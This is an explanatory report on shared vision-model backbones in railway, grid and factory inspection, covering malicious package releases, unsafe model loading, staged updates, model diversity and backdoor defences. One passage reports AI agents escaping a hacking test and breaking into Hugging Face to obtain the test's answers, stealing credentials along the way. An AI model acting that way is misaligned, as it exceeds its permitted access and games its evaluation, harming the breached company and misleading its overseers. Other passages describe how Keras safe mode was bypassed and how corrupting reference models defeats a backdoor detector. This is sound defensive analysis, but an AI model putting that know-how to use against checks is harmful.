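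Version 8.3.45 spread within seconds. It sent each computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, to a web service that kept only the first 100 requests. The 100 requests from Linux computers arrived within 43 seconds, and 44 of them came from GitHub's automated build service. Schulz and colleagues estimate that the 100 requests came from about 50 computers, since each sent two. Many of these computers had probably installed the newest version automatically.

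The harm again came through code, and Schulz and colleagues found no sign that the attacker had used a malicious model. Scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several YOLO model files as malicious, but the researchers examined the warnings and concluded that they were false alarms. The incident shows that a shared vision library can carry malicious code to many users at once, but it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned YOLO's weights.

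The same kind of record could cover training, listing the training code, the starting weights and a hash of each dataset, much like the ancestry fields in an AI bill of materials. The computing service that ran the training would sign it. The record would correctly identify a dataset that contained poisoned images, but it wouldn't reveal the poisoning. An operator can't create such a record for a backbone that somebody else trained years ago, but it can easily start keeping one for its own fine-tuning.

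### Loading a model safely

Some model files can run code as soon as someone opens them. The usual cause is pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects instead of just their contents. Torchvision's ResNet files use it. Safer formats restrict what a file can contain, and safer settings restrict what the software will accept.

| Format or setting | What it allows | Remaining risk besides altered weights |
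|---|---|---|
| Pickle, unrestricted | Instructions that can call any Python function | The file can take over the computer |
| PyTorch's "weights only" setting | Pickle files containing only arrays of numbers and simple values | Flaws in the loader, such as one that PyTorch fixed in version 2.6; code for the network from an untrusted source |
| Safetensors | A short description followed by raw numbers | Code for the network from an untrusted source |
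| ONNX | Weights and a network made from a fixed list of operations | A backdoor in the network's architecture |
| Keras with "safe mode" | Weights and a description that Keras turns back into a working network | Flaws in the checks Keras makes |

None of these formats protects against altered weights, because a backdoored model's weights are ordinary numbers and any format will store them.

Software that advertises safe loading can still have serious flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras, a popular library for neural networks, and Skops, which stores simpler kinds of model. The flaws let a model file run any code the attacker chose.

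Three of the flaws were in Keras. A model file could name an ordinary Python function as a network layer, including a function that runs system commands. Keras's developers responded by accepting functions only from a short list of trusted modules, most of them Keras's own. The researchers then used Keras's internal functions to switch safe mode off and load a malicious model. They also found that safe mode had no effect on files in an older format, and that Keras gave no warning of this. The developers have since fixed all three flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that it no longer regards safe mode as a security boundary.

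Digregorio and colleagues also uploaded their malicious files to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site's scanners caught some of them but labelled two Skops files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported that format. The scanners also flagged harmless Keras files as unsafe. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe, and the operator should at least check whether the scanner can read the file's format.

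Labels can still influence engineers. In a survey by the same researchers, 53 people who had loaded or shared models rated how comfortable they would be running certain pieces of code. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised the average rating from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and not representative.

Safe weight formats don't prevent attacks through other parts of a model package that can run code. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* describes flaws in three libraries from Nvidia, Salesforce and Apple, one of which processes images. Each could run code hidden in a model's metadata (descriptive information). The developers had fixed the flaws by the end of July 2025, and despite the headline, the security company that found them knew of no attacks as of December. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent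 Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a campaign that used fake models. Their configuration files pointed to malicious Python files, which ran if the user had turned on a setting called "trust_remote_code". Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and the investigators found no real victims.

An engineer should load a new backbone on a computer with no network connection and no stored passwords. The Privacy Filter script could not have fetched its commands there and would have found little to steal. The engineer should load only the weights into the company's own trusted definition of the network, save them in safetensors format, and check on test pictures that the features haven't changed. The converted file has a different hash and isn't covered by the publisher's signature, so the company should record both hashes and sign the new file itself.

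All these flaws threaten the computer that loads a model. Digregorio and colleagues cite a count of 51,700 models on Hugging Face that scanners had flagged for unsafe or suspicious content by April 2025, though some of these are presumably false alarms. The count doesn't show how common backdoored weights are, because the scanners look for suspicious code.

### Keeping an internal copy

The company should keep the approved file on its own servers, and every camera should get it from there. The company can then rebuild its systems even if the publisher deletes the model, and a break-in at the repository cannot change what the cameras receive.

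Such a break-in happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software and ran code on one of its servers. The intruder, an AI agent, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agent had been running on OpenAI models during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI believed the models had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

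Hugging Face said in its first statement that there was no evidence the agent had altered any publicly downloadable model, and that it had checked its published software packages and found them clean. Its later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gives more detail. According to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. So the harm in this case, too, came through code, and nobody has reported altered weights.

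These findings don't completely rule out tampering. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the agent had gained write access to internal systems, even though Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that reached users. The investigators could also rule out only what their surviving records covered.

An operator can check a file against its own records instead of relying on Hugging Face's investigation. The earliest action the investigators recovered took place on 9 July. If the railway recorded file A's full hash before then and the file on the site still has the same hash, the intruder did not change it. A company that first downloaded the file in August can't make this comparison alone, but it could ask another company for an older hash.

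### Pinning versions

Pinning means specifying which version of each component a system may use. For a model on Hugging Face, this is done by giving the identifier of one saved version instead of using the repository's latest contents. For software libraries, PyPI recommends pinning both the version number and a hash used to check the file. A system pinned to an Ultralytics version from before 8.3.41 would not have installed any of the malicious releases.

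Version pins have to cover every part that can change separately. The Ultralytics library downloads a standard set of YOLO weights if it can't find the requested file on the computer. A factory that pins only the library could still receive weights that nobody there approved. It should store the weights locally and block the system from downloading others.

Pinning also blocks security fixes, so somebody has to follow announcements about each pinned component and decide when to upgrade. If the company records which image library each system uses, it can quickly find the systems affected by a vulnerability.

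### How one update can stop millions of computers

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest computer outages on record, with no attacker involved. Its Falcon program monitors computers for signs of an attack and regularly receives small configuration files that describe new threats. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers worldwide. The file required 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it crashed, which also crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checks had missed the mismatch because they also contained a bug.

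CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, hospitals and banks had to cancel or delay services. Many computers could not run long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to delete the file from each one by hand.

Some customers had chosen to run an older version of Falcon as a precaution. This didn't protect them, because their choice applied only to the program. CrowdStrike sent configuration files to everyone at once to protect customers quickly against new attacks. It later began releasing these files in stages and gave customers some control over when to accept them.

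The outage didn't involve a vision model, but a supplier of inspection cameras could cause a similar outage. Suppose the supplier replaces a backbone that outputs 1,024 features with one that outputs 768, and forgets to replace the heads. Every camera that installs the update stops working. If the supplier sends the update to all its customers overnight, the grid company and the railway lose their cameras on the same morning.

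### Releasing in stages

Staged release limits the damage by updating a few devices first. The railway could introduce its new backbone, with a head trained for it, in four stages:

1. Run the new model on stored pictures with known answers, including snow, glare and rare defects.
2. Run it alongside the old one on new pictures, while engineers continue to act only on the old model's output.
3. Switch a few cameras to the new model.
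4. Switch the rest in groups, with a pause after each group.

The first cameras updated should include every type of hardware and as wide a range of conditions as possible. Testing an update on ten cameras at one sunny station would not show how it performs in snow. The railway should not update a system and its backup in the same group.

A trial on a few cameras quickly reveals whether an update makes them crash, but a drop in the model's accuracy is much harder to notice. Suppose the old model misses 5 per cent of real defects and the new one misses 10 per cent. The railway needs about 150 real defects to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A few cameras could take years to photograph that many.

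The second stage avoids most of this wait. If the two models give different answers on 80 of 10,000 new pictures, an engineer can examine those 80 and count how often each model was right. The comparison cannot reveal defects that both models miss, but the update didn't cause those misses. The second stage may still take a long time to cover rare conditions, which is why the first stage needs old pictures of them.

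### Rolling back

If the new version fails, the railway needs to be able to restore the old one before it knows what went wrong. It therefore has to save the old backbone, head, image library and threshold for reporting a defect as a set. Restoring file A without its old head would be useless, because a head trained on the new backbone's features won't work with file A's.

During an attack, a company should return to a version it tested before the attack began. A company that responded to the first Ultralytics warnings by always installing the newest release could have received the compromised 8.3.45 two days later. Cameras should accept only a short list of approved versions, because otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old one that has a valid signature but a known flaw.

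Rolling back a model doesn't undo what the faulty version did. If that version sent out passwords, a company has to replace them. If it missed defects, they are still on the track, so a railway should keep its pictures and run the restored model on all those the faulty version examined. A factory may have to recall parts.

### Staged release or fast patching

Staged release has a cost when an update fixes a security flaw, because devices in the later groups stay vulnerable while they wait. Let f be the probability that an update is faulty, h the daily probability that an attacker exploits the flaw on an unpatched device, and d the number of days of waiting. If the trial group always reveals a faulty update, waiting is worthwhile when:

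f × (loss from a faulty update) > h × d × (loss from an attack)

A company can weigh the risk of a bad update against the risk of delaying a patch by counting the devices it expects to lose to each. Suppose it has 1,000 cameras, and 1 update in 200 disables every camera that installs it. Updating them all at once disables 5 cameras on average. Trying the update on 10 cameras first reduces the average to 0.05, but leaves the other 990 unpatched for three days. If attackers break into 1 in 1,000 unpatched cameras per day, they reach about 3 during the delay, which is fewer than the roughly 5 saved by the trial, so waiting is better. If the rate is 1 in 100, they reach about 29, and patching at once is better. The two losses are equal at a rate of 1 in 600 per day.

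The probabilities are invented, and an operator will rarely know the real ones, but the comparison still supports a few rules. The company can release new weights slowly because they seldom fix an urgent security flaw. It can also take its time updating cameras that an attacker can't reach over a network. A fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting on exposed equipment should go out within hours. Even then, the company can usually run a short trial first, and an hour's trial on a small group of computers would probably have exposed CrowdStrike's error. The company can also disconnect the vulnerable devices from outside networks while it tests the fix.

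An average of 5 disabled cameras here means a 1 in 200 chance of losing all 1,000 at once. If that would stop the trains, the company should assign a higher loss to a faulty update and to any attack that could spread to every camera.

Some equipment receives updates only when a crew visits it, perhaps once a year. A sealed camera on a pylon would probably have missed all the malicious Ultralytics releases, which were available for little more than 12 hours in total. But such a camera can also keep a known flaw for years. Old software is common even where updating is easy. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer versions, including those with the security fixes.

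For such equipment, the company has to restrict what can reach the device. It can keep the camera on a separate network and accept only safetensors files that it has signed. It should also keep an identical camera with the same old software in the workshop and try each update on it before a crew leaves. If several changes have accumulated since the last visit, the company should add them one at a time in the workshop so that it can tell which one caused a fault.

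The camera also needs room for two complete versions, so it can return to the old one by itself if the new one fails to start. Otherwise, a crew that can visit ten cameras a day would need 20 working days to fix 200 pylon cameras after a bad update. The company also needs a plan for replacing the key that the camera uses to check signatures. If the company loses its private key and has installed no spare public key, the crew has to visit each camera before that camera can accept another update.

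## Choosing diverse models, sensors and fallbacks

Testing, auditing and careful updates make a harmful flaw in a shared backbone less likely, but they can't rule one out. A company can also limit the damage by not depending on a single backbone. Model diversity means using models different enough that they tend not to fail on the same images. It can serve two purposes, which call for different choices.

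Within one system, a second model can catch the first one's errors. If a factory checks each part with two models that rarely miss the same cracks, fewer cracked parts reach customers.

Diversity across operators makes it less likely that many companies' systems will fail in the same week, but it doesn't make any one system more reliable. In the earlier example, 100 systems all fail together in 1 per cent of weeks. If their owners split evenly among four unrelated backbones with the same failure rate, at least one group of 25 fails in about 4 per cent of weeks, but all 100 almost never fail at once.

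A company that diversifies its own models can make failures shared across companies more likely. If every factory adds CLIP to its existing ResNet, each gets a second check on its parts, but a flaw in CLIP can now affect all of them.

### Why separate development is not enough

N-version programming, which dates from 1978 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), applies a similar idea to software. Several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and the computer takes the majority answer. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently.

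*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 trial cases before the experiment began. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

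The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent with 99 per cent confidence.

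About half the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared failures linked programs from different universities, so common teaching doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Likewise, a hairline crack in glare is probably hard for most vision models.

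Knight and Leveson's result came from one fairly small program, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method still objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused some of them of misdescribing the work, which had examined only whether failures were statistically independent.

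After running a newer experiment, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called it debatable how strongly such failures are correlated, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required failure rate is extremely low. To show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to test them for more than a billion hours.

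*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that physical parts wear out at different times, so a spare usually works when the original breaks, but a software design fault is present in every copy from the start. The same is true of a design fault in a vision model.

### What two-out-of-three voting gains

Suppose three models inspect each picture and the system takes the majority answer. Each model fails on a picture with probability p = 0.01. If they fail independently, the vote fails when at least two do:

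P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

This is about 34 times lower than the failure rate of one model. Suppose instead that a tenth of each model's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail together (a beta factor of 0.1). The vote fails when that cause occurs, with probability 0.001, or when two models fail separately, with probability about 3 × 0.009². The total is about 0.0012, four times as high as under independence.

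| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that the vote fails |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 |
| 5% | 0.0008 |
| 10% | 0.0012 |
| 30% | 0.0031 |
| All | 0.0100 |

When the common-cause share is 10 per cent, expanding a majority vote from three models to five with the same common cause reduces the failure probability only from 0.0012 to 0.0010. Keeping three models and halving the share to 5 per cent reduces it to 0.0008. A company with three models therefore usually gains more by making them less alike than by adding others.

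*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring a vote's gain as a fraction of the gain expected if failures were independent. Here that fraction is 90 per cent, but the vote still fails four times as often as the independent calculation predicts. An operator should therefore ask for the failure rate as well.

A majority is not the only possible rule, and it may not be the best one for inspection. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, describe three rules for combining detectors. The system can report an object if any detector finds it, if at least half do, or only if all do. Suppose each of three models misses 10 per cent of cracked parts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound ones, with independent errors:

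| The system reports a crack if | Cracks missed | Sound parts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone is in use and reports it | 10% | 2% |
| Any of the three reports it | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| At least two report it | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| All three report it | 27% | Under 0.001% |

If a missed crack could injure someone and a false alarm takes only a minute of an inspector's time, the factory should probably act on any one report. If acting on a report stops the whole line, requiring a majority may be better. Common causes of failure make the small figures in the table too low, as they do for the vote above.

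Nagao and Machida also give a way to judge a set of detectors before choosing a rule for combining them. They count the share of objects that at least one detector gets right and the share that all get right, and argue that the combined system's accuracy must lie between the two. If at least one detector is right on 98 per cent of rail fastenings and all are right on 85 per cent, no rule can raise accuracy above 98 per cent, because every detector is wrong on the remaining 2 per cent.

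### Ranking the ways to make models differ

Each way of making two models differ removes some shared causes of failure and leaves others. The table lists these changes from smallest to largest, assuming each row also includes the changes above it.

| What differs | Shared causes it removes | Shared causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Design, pretraining data, publisher, camera |
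| Architecture | Limits of one design | Pretraining data, publisher, camera |
| Pretraining data | Gaps, false associations and planted pictures in one dataset | Publisher, camera |
| Developer | One publisher's training habits, accounts and update system | Camera |
| Sensor | Glare, a dirty lens, altered image files | Power, network, mounting, maintenance crew |

The random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. If a company downloads a frozen backbone, a new seed changes only the head, so it adds even less diversity than the top row indicates.

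The best evidence for much of this order comes from Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with other models of similar accuracy on ImageNet and counted the pictures that exactly one model of each pair got right. The count was lowest for pairs that differed only in their seed. It rose with changes to the training settings, then the architecture, then the training method, and was highest for pairs with different training datasets. (The most different pairs usually changed both method and data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two.)

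These differences made combinations more accurate. The ResNet-50 scored 76.5 per cent alone, and ALIGN, which learned from captioned web pictures as CLIP did, scored 75.5 per cent. Together they scored 83.4 per cent. A CLIP model was better than the ResNet on human-made objects but worse on nature. Even a weaker model can help if it differs enough. One model improved from 82.9 to as much as 86.7 per cent when the researchers combined it with models that scored no more than 77.4 per cent alone.

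Two companies that fine-tune the same file may end up with especially similar models. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) examines networks that started from the same weights but were trained on separate pictures. Averaging the weights of two such networks gave a model that worked about as well as either, which suggests that training had not moved them far apart. ResNet and VGG networks of this kind also made the same mistakes more often than networks with different starting weights did. The grid company and the railway both started from file A, so separate training pictures alone probably haven't made their models very different.

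Li and colleagues point out that using a different supplier helps less if it trains on the same public dataset. Even a different developer may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, on one dataset, two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The paper reports no publicly stated relationship between them.

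The table is therefore a guide to which candidates to test first. An operator should then use its own images to measure the error correlation of each pair, and check whether an image altered to mislead one model also misleads the other.

### How well newer combinations work

Recent results are less encouraging than those from 2021, though most come from models that do tasks other than inspection. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures, from eight families such as Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo. The models' scores on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. On the main test set, the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters.

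By a standard formula, n models with an average correlation of r are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent models. Five Qwen models with a correlation of 0.67 are therefore equivalent to only about 1.4 independent models.

A vote among all 17 models, weighted by their accuracy, scored 86.7 per cent on the main test set, against 86.3 per cent for the best single model. Choosing the best answer to each question would have scored 95.1 per cent, but that requires knowing in advance which model to believe. On another test set, the vote did slightly worse than the best single model. Across the three test sets, a wrong majority outvoted the best model on 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of questions.

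Bugaud tried combining each model family's answers into one before the families voted. On the main test set, this recovered 26 per cent of the questions that the best model had answered correctly but the majority had got wrong. However, it lowered the score by 1.5 points on a much larger set of easy questions. A version that gave strong families more weight improved the overall score by half a point. The same approach hurt accuracy on questions that required reading text, because the largest family was also the best at reading. A company should check how good each model is before giving unrelated models equal votes.

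Language models show the same problem more strongly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model answered correctly. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that two models from different families had more similar errors than two models of different sizes from the same family. That study compared only a handful of arrangements, so it doesn't show that this is usually the case.

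Some evidence from transport is more favourable. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined three image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and tested them on adversarial examples. They report that single models lost much of their accuracy and that the combination lost considerably less. A simple majority vote gives no result if all three models give different answers, so the researchers combined the models' probabilities and gave more weight to models whose typical mistakes were less dangerous. Misreading a 20 limit as a 70 limit, for example, is more dangerous than confusing two warning signs.

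Before relying on a combination of models to resist attackers, an operator should test it with images altered to mislead all the models at once. An attacker who can download three public backbones can search for a change to an image that shifts the features in all three. This is harder than misleading one backbone, but the design does not prevent it.

### Using disagreement to expose a backdoor

A second model can also help detect tampering. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect backbone's features with those of trusted reference backbones. It relies on the observation that large models tend to represent the same pictures as similar to each other, even when trained separately and by different methods. As with DEFUSE, a mismatch exposes the trigger, but this defence doesn't have to generate a picture.

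The defence can't compare features from different backbones directly, because they differ in length and meaning. It therefore needs a small network that learns to compare them:

1. Pass a set of clean pictures through the suspect backbone and the references.
2. Train the network to give a high score when all the features come from the same picture.
3. Train it to give a low score when the features come from different pictures.
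4. In operation, flag any picture with a low score.

In simplified form, the score is the average similarity between the suspect's features and each reference's, after the network has converted them to a common form:

score = average over k of cos(s, r_k)

Here s is the suspect backbone's converted features, r_k is those of reference k, and cos is 1 when features point in the same direction. Another version of the network repairs the suspect's features instead of flagging the picture. It moves them towards values that fit the references, so the system can still give an answer. Neither version needs the suspect's weights, its training data or any picture with a trigger.

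Chen and colleagues tested the repair on ImageNet pictures against seven backdoor attacks on a DINO backbone. It cut the average attack success rate from 99 to 3 per cent and raised accuracy on pictures with triggers from under 1 to 66 per cent, without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. For two attacks on CLIP, the success rate fell to zero. The repair worked less well on adversarial examples, 36 per cent of which still succeeded.

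All these results assume that the references are clean. The researchers also tested what happens if the attacker compromises some of them, using DINOv2, SigLIP2 (a Google model that, like CLIP, learned from captions), AIMv2 and VLM2Vec as the four references.

| References the attacker reached | Attack success | Pictures with triggers read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.5% |
| One, but not SigLIP2 | 0% | 59 to 60% |
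| SigLIP2 only | 26% | 32% |
| Two, without SigLIP2 | Up to 0.5% | 49 to 53% |
| Two, including SigLIP2 | 46 to 78% | 4 to 7% |
| Three, without SigLIP2 | 4% | 34% |
| Three, including SigLIP2 | 68 to 96% | Under 1% |
| All four | 100% | 0% |

The defence could survive losing three of its four references if SigLIP2 remained, but losing SigLIP2 alone let a quarter of the attacks through. The four references therefore gave much less protection than one would expect from their number. An operator who uses this method should test the defence by corrupting each reference in turn to find out which one it depends on most.

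The paper's mathematical guarantee also covers less than an inspection system needs. It applies only to images whose features in the suspect backbone are unrelated to their features in the references. A trigger that makes a cracked insulator look like a sound one changes the features far less than that, so this defence might miss it for the same reason as DEFUSE. Nobody has published a test of this on industrial images. Running the references on every image also takes computing power that a small trackside camera may not have.

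### When models agree too much

If two good models nearly always agree, a disagreement between them is strong evidence that something is wrong. But the same tendency to agree can make diversity less useful. If the models also agree when they are both mistaken, comparing their outputs will miss the errors it was meant to catch.

Chen and colleagues found that trained models largely agree on which pictures are similar to each other, while untrained models barely agree at all. This doesn't show that the trained models misread the same pictures. For language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) concludes that similar internal features are a poor guide to shared errors, and that it is better to choose models by how their answers differ. It also finds that the models were most alike on the problems they failed, where similarity does the most harm.

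An operator could therefore have a reference that exposes a crude backdoor but catches few additional ordinary misses, or the reverse, so it should test for each separately. The test for ordinary misses needs pictures of rare and difficult faults, because any models will mostly agree on clear daylight pictures.

Popular reference models also become shared components. DINOv2 and SigLIP2 are good choices because many people have studied them, and many operators may choose them for the same reason. A hidden flaw in SigLIP2 could weaken the backdoor check at every company that uses it as a reference, even if those companies run different inspection models. Two operators can reduce this risk by choosing different references of similar quality. An operator can also keep its choice secret, although an attacker could guess that it is one of a few well-known models and prepare for all of them.

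### The case for sharing one model

Using several models has drawbacks that could outweigh the benefits. A backbone that thousands of engineers use is more likely to have documented flaws, published tests and a working update process than an obscure one chosen for being different. One thorough audit of a shared model can also serve many operators, including the railway and the factory. Nobody seems to have measured whether widely shared vision models are safer in practice, but the argument is reasonable.

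In the voting example, three models each fail on 1 per cent of pictures. If 30 per cent of failures have a common cause, the vote fails on about 0.31 per cent of pictures. A company that could cut one model's failure rate to 0.3 per cent by spending the same money on better training pictures would do slightly better with one model. If the common-cause share is only 10 per cent, the single model would have to reach about 0.12 per cent to match the vote. The choice therefore depends on how much one model can still improve and how much the alternatives differ, both of which a company can measure.

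Each added model also has its own supply chain, so somebody has to verify its file, follow its security announcements, test its updates and keep an old version ready. If 1 in 1,000 published models had a backdoor (the same invented figure as before), the chance of at least one backdoor among three models from separate sources would be about 3 in 1,000.

When three models inspect for cracks, the harm one backdoored model can do depends on the voting rule. If one detection is enough to flag a crack, the backdoored model can cause false alarms but can't block detections by the other two. If two detections are needed, it can hide a crack only when another model also misses it. If all three are needed, it can hide any crack by itself.

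This protection disappears if the models run on the same computer and one of them contains malicious code, which could change the other models' answers or the vote. A company that adds models for safety should therefore keep at least the voting program on a separate computer, where no model supplier can update it.

Knight and Leveson mention a similar warning from hardware engineering, that redundancy can lower a system's reliability because it adds parts that can fail. For many factories, one well-tested model with a simple check that doesn't use a neural network may be safer than three models that staff have no time to maintain. The case for sharing a backbone is weaker for companies as a group, since even an excellent one can fail at all of them at once.

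### Sensors that fail for other reasons

Three unrelated models that use the same camera will all receive a bad image if its lens is dirty. A second sensor can remove this common cause of failure, as well as the shared backbone, but only if it measures something that reveals the fault.

Different sensors suit different faults:

- Radar can detect a car on a level crossing in fog or darkness, but it may miss a small object lying close to the ground.
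- Thermal cameras can find an overheating connector, but a cracked insulator may be no warmer than a sound one.
- Electrical measurements can show that a solar panel is producing too little or that current is leaking across an insulator, though often not exactly where the fault is.
- Ultrasound can find cracks inside a rail or a casting that no ordinary camera could see, but it usually needs close contact and takes longer.

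The company also has to check how the second sensor's data is processed. A supplier may well pass a thermal camera's images through a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. If that backbone is file A, the thermal and ordinary cameras still depend on the same weights. An alarm that sounds when any point exceeds 90°C doesn't have this problem.

A camera and a radar on the same pole can also fail together because they share a power supply and a network cable. A truck that hits the pole can disable both, and ice can cover both. The same crew may install both at the wrong angle, and one faulty update to the computer that combines their readings can disable the pair.

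### Deciding what an image may trigger

A system needs a rule for what to do when two sources disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples from transport. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs for signals and points, and the signals turned red if the results differed. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could still fly and land safely using backup procedures.

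These rules work because a safe state exists, but reaching it interrupts operations or adds work. In the earlier example, the factory's two models disagreed on 140 of 10,000 parts and were both wrong on another 30. If the line stopped at every disagreement, there would be 140 stops for each 10,000 parts. If the sorting gate instead sent those parts to a person who needed 30 seconds for each, checking them would take about 70 minutes. Neither arrangement catches the 30 parts on which both models are wrong.

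A sensible general rule is that an image alone may start an action that is cheap to reverse, while a dangerous or expensive action needs other evidence. For the six systems in the example inventory, this might mean:

| System | What an image alone may do | Second source | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: insulators | Book an inspection | A crew's close examination, or measurements of leaking current | Crew time and wasted trips |
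| Grid: substation | Alert the control room | Temperature, current and voltage readings | Extra sensors and more alarms |
| Railway: track | Request an urgent check, with a temporary speed limit | Ultrasound, or an engineer at the site | Delayed trains |
| Railway: level crossing | Keep the signal at red, but never turn it green | Radar | False stops |
| Factory: metal parts | Set a part aside | Ultrasound, X-ray or inspection by hand | Slower production |
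| Factory: robot arm | Stop the arm, but never restart it | Force sensors and a light barrier | Lost production |

The level crossing shows the trade-off most clearly. Suppose 200 trains pass each day, and the camera and the radar each give a false alarm for one train in 1,000. If either sensor can keep the signal at red, about two trains are stopped wrongly every five days, twice as many as with one sensor. The benefit is that fewer real obstacles are missed. If each sensor misses 1 per cent of them, and the misses are independent, both sensors miss only 1 in 10,000. Signallers who see too many false stops may start to override the system, so the railway should record every override and take it into account when judging how much the second sensor helps.

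Much of the grid company's equipment has no safe default state equivalent to a red signal. Disconnecting a transformer because of a camera's mistake could cut off a hospital, and leaving a burning one connected could be worse. Relays that respond directly to current and voltage already protect this equipment without using images, and the camera should not be able to override them, either to disconnect equipment or to keep it connected. It can alert the operator to signs of a problem that the relays have not yet detected, such as smoke.

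An attacker could also exploit automatic stops, because a trigger that only degrades a frozen backbone's features could halt every train or production line that stops on a camera alarm. An operator can set a limit in advance, such as three image-only stops in an hour across the network. Beyond that limit, the system should hand over to the second sensors and to staff, and run at reduced speed if necessary. It shouldn't ignore the cameras, because the alarms might be real.

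### Checking by hand what the model passed

A stop rule can't catch a fault that every source misses. To find these shared misses, people have to inspect a random sample of the items the system passed. Checking only the flagged items would reveal only false alarms.

Suppose the grid company has 10,000 insulators, of which 100 are cracked. In a normal year, the model misses 5 of the cracked ones. In a year when the backbone works poorly on images from a new drone camera, it misses 50. If a crew examines 300 random insulators that the model passed, it has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one cracked insulator in the bad year and a 14 per cent chance in the normal year. Finding one would justify examining more insulators, though it would not prove that the model had failed. At 20 insulators a day, the sample would take the crew 15 working days. The company could reduce this work by using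 close-up photographs, as long as a person examines them instead of the same model.

Manual inspection is also the last fallback if a railway has to switch a model off, and capacity then matters more than accuracy. A track engineer who checks a few flagged places each day can't suddenly examine a whole network. The railway should work out how many kilometres its staff could inspect in a week without the model, rank the lines by how dangerous a missed defect would be, and decide which would need speed limits until someone had checked them. It should also practise switching to manual inspection on one line while nothing is wrong.

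## Coordinating between operators, sectors and regulators

A railway can trace the vision model in every camera it owns to a published pretrained model and still not know that a factory in the next town uses the same model. To estimate how often its systems and the factory's will fail together, the railway needs the factory's model inventory, and companies rarely show these inventories to outsiders.

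Even a company that knew other systems shared its backbone would have little reason to switch alone, because an unrelated backbone of equal quality wouldn't make its own system more reliable. In the earlier example of 100 systems, the company would pay for the testing and retraining, and the other 99 would still fail together.

When a company chooses a less common backbone, most of the benefit goes to other people, such as passengers and customers who would otherwise lose several services in the same week. The company itself benefits mainly if failing alone costs it less than failing at the same time as everyone else, for instance because it can still hire inspection crews. Managers may also find the common choice safer for themselves, because if an unusual backbone misses a broken rail, someone has to explain why the railway chose it.

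*The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that no company can defend alone against weaknesses that span multiple companies. Its examples are mostly language models, but the reasoning also applies to a shared vision backbone.

### What operators could do together

| Measure | Who could run it | What an attacker could learn | Does it exist? |
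|---|---|---|---|
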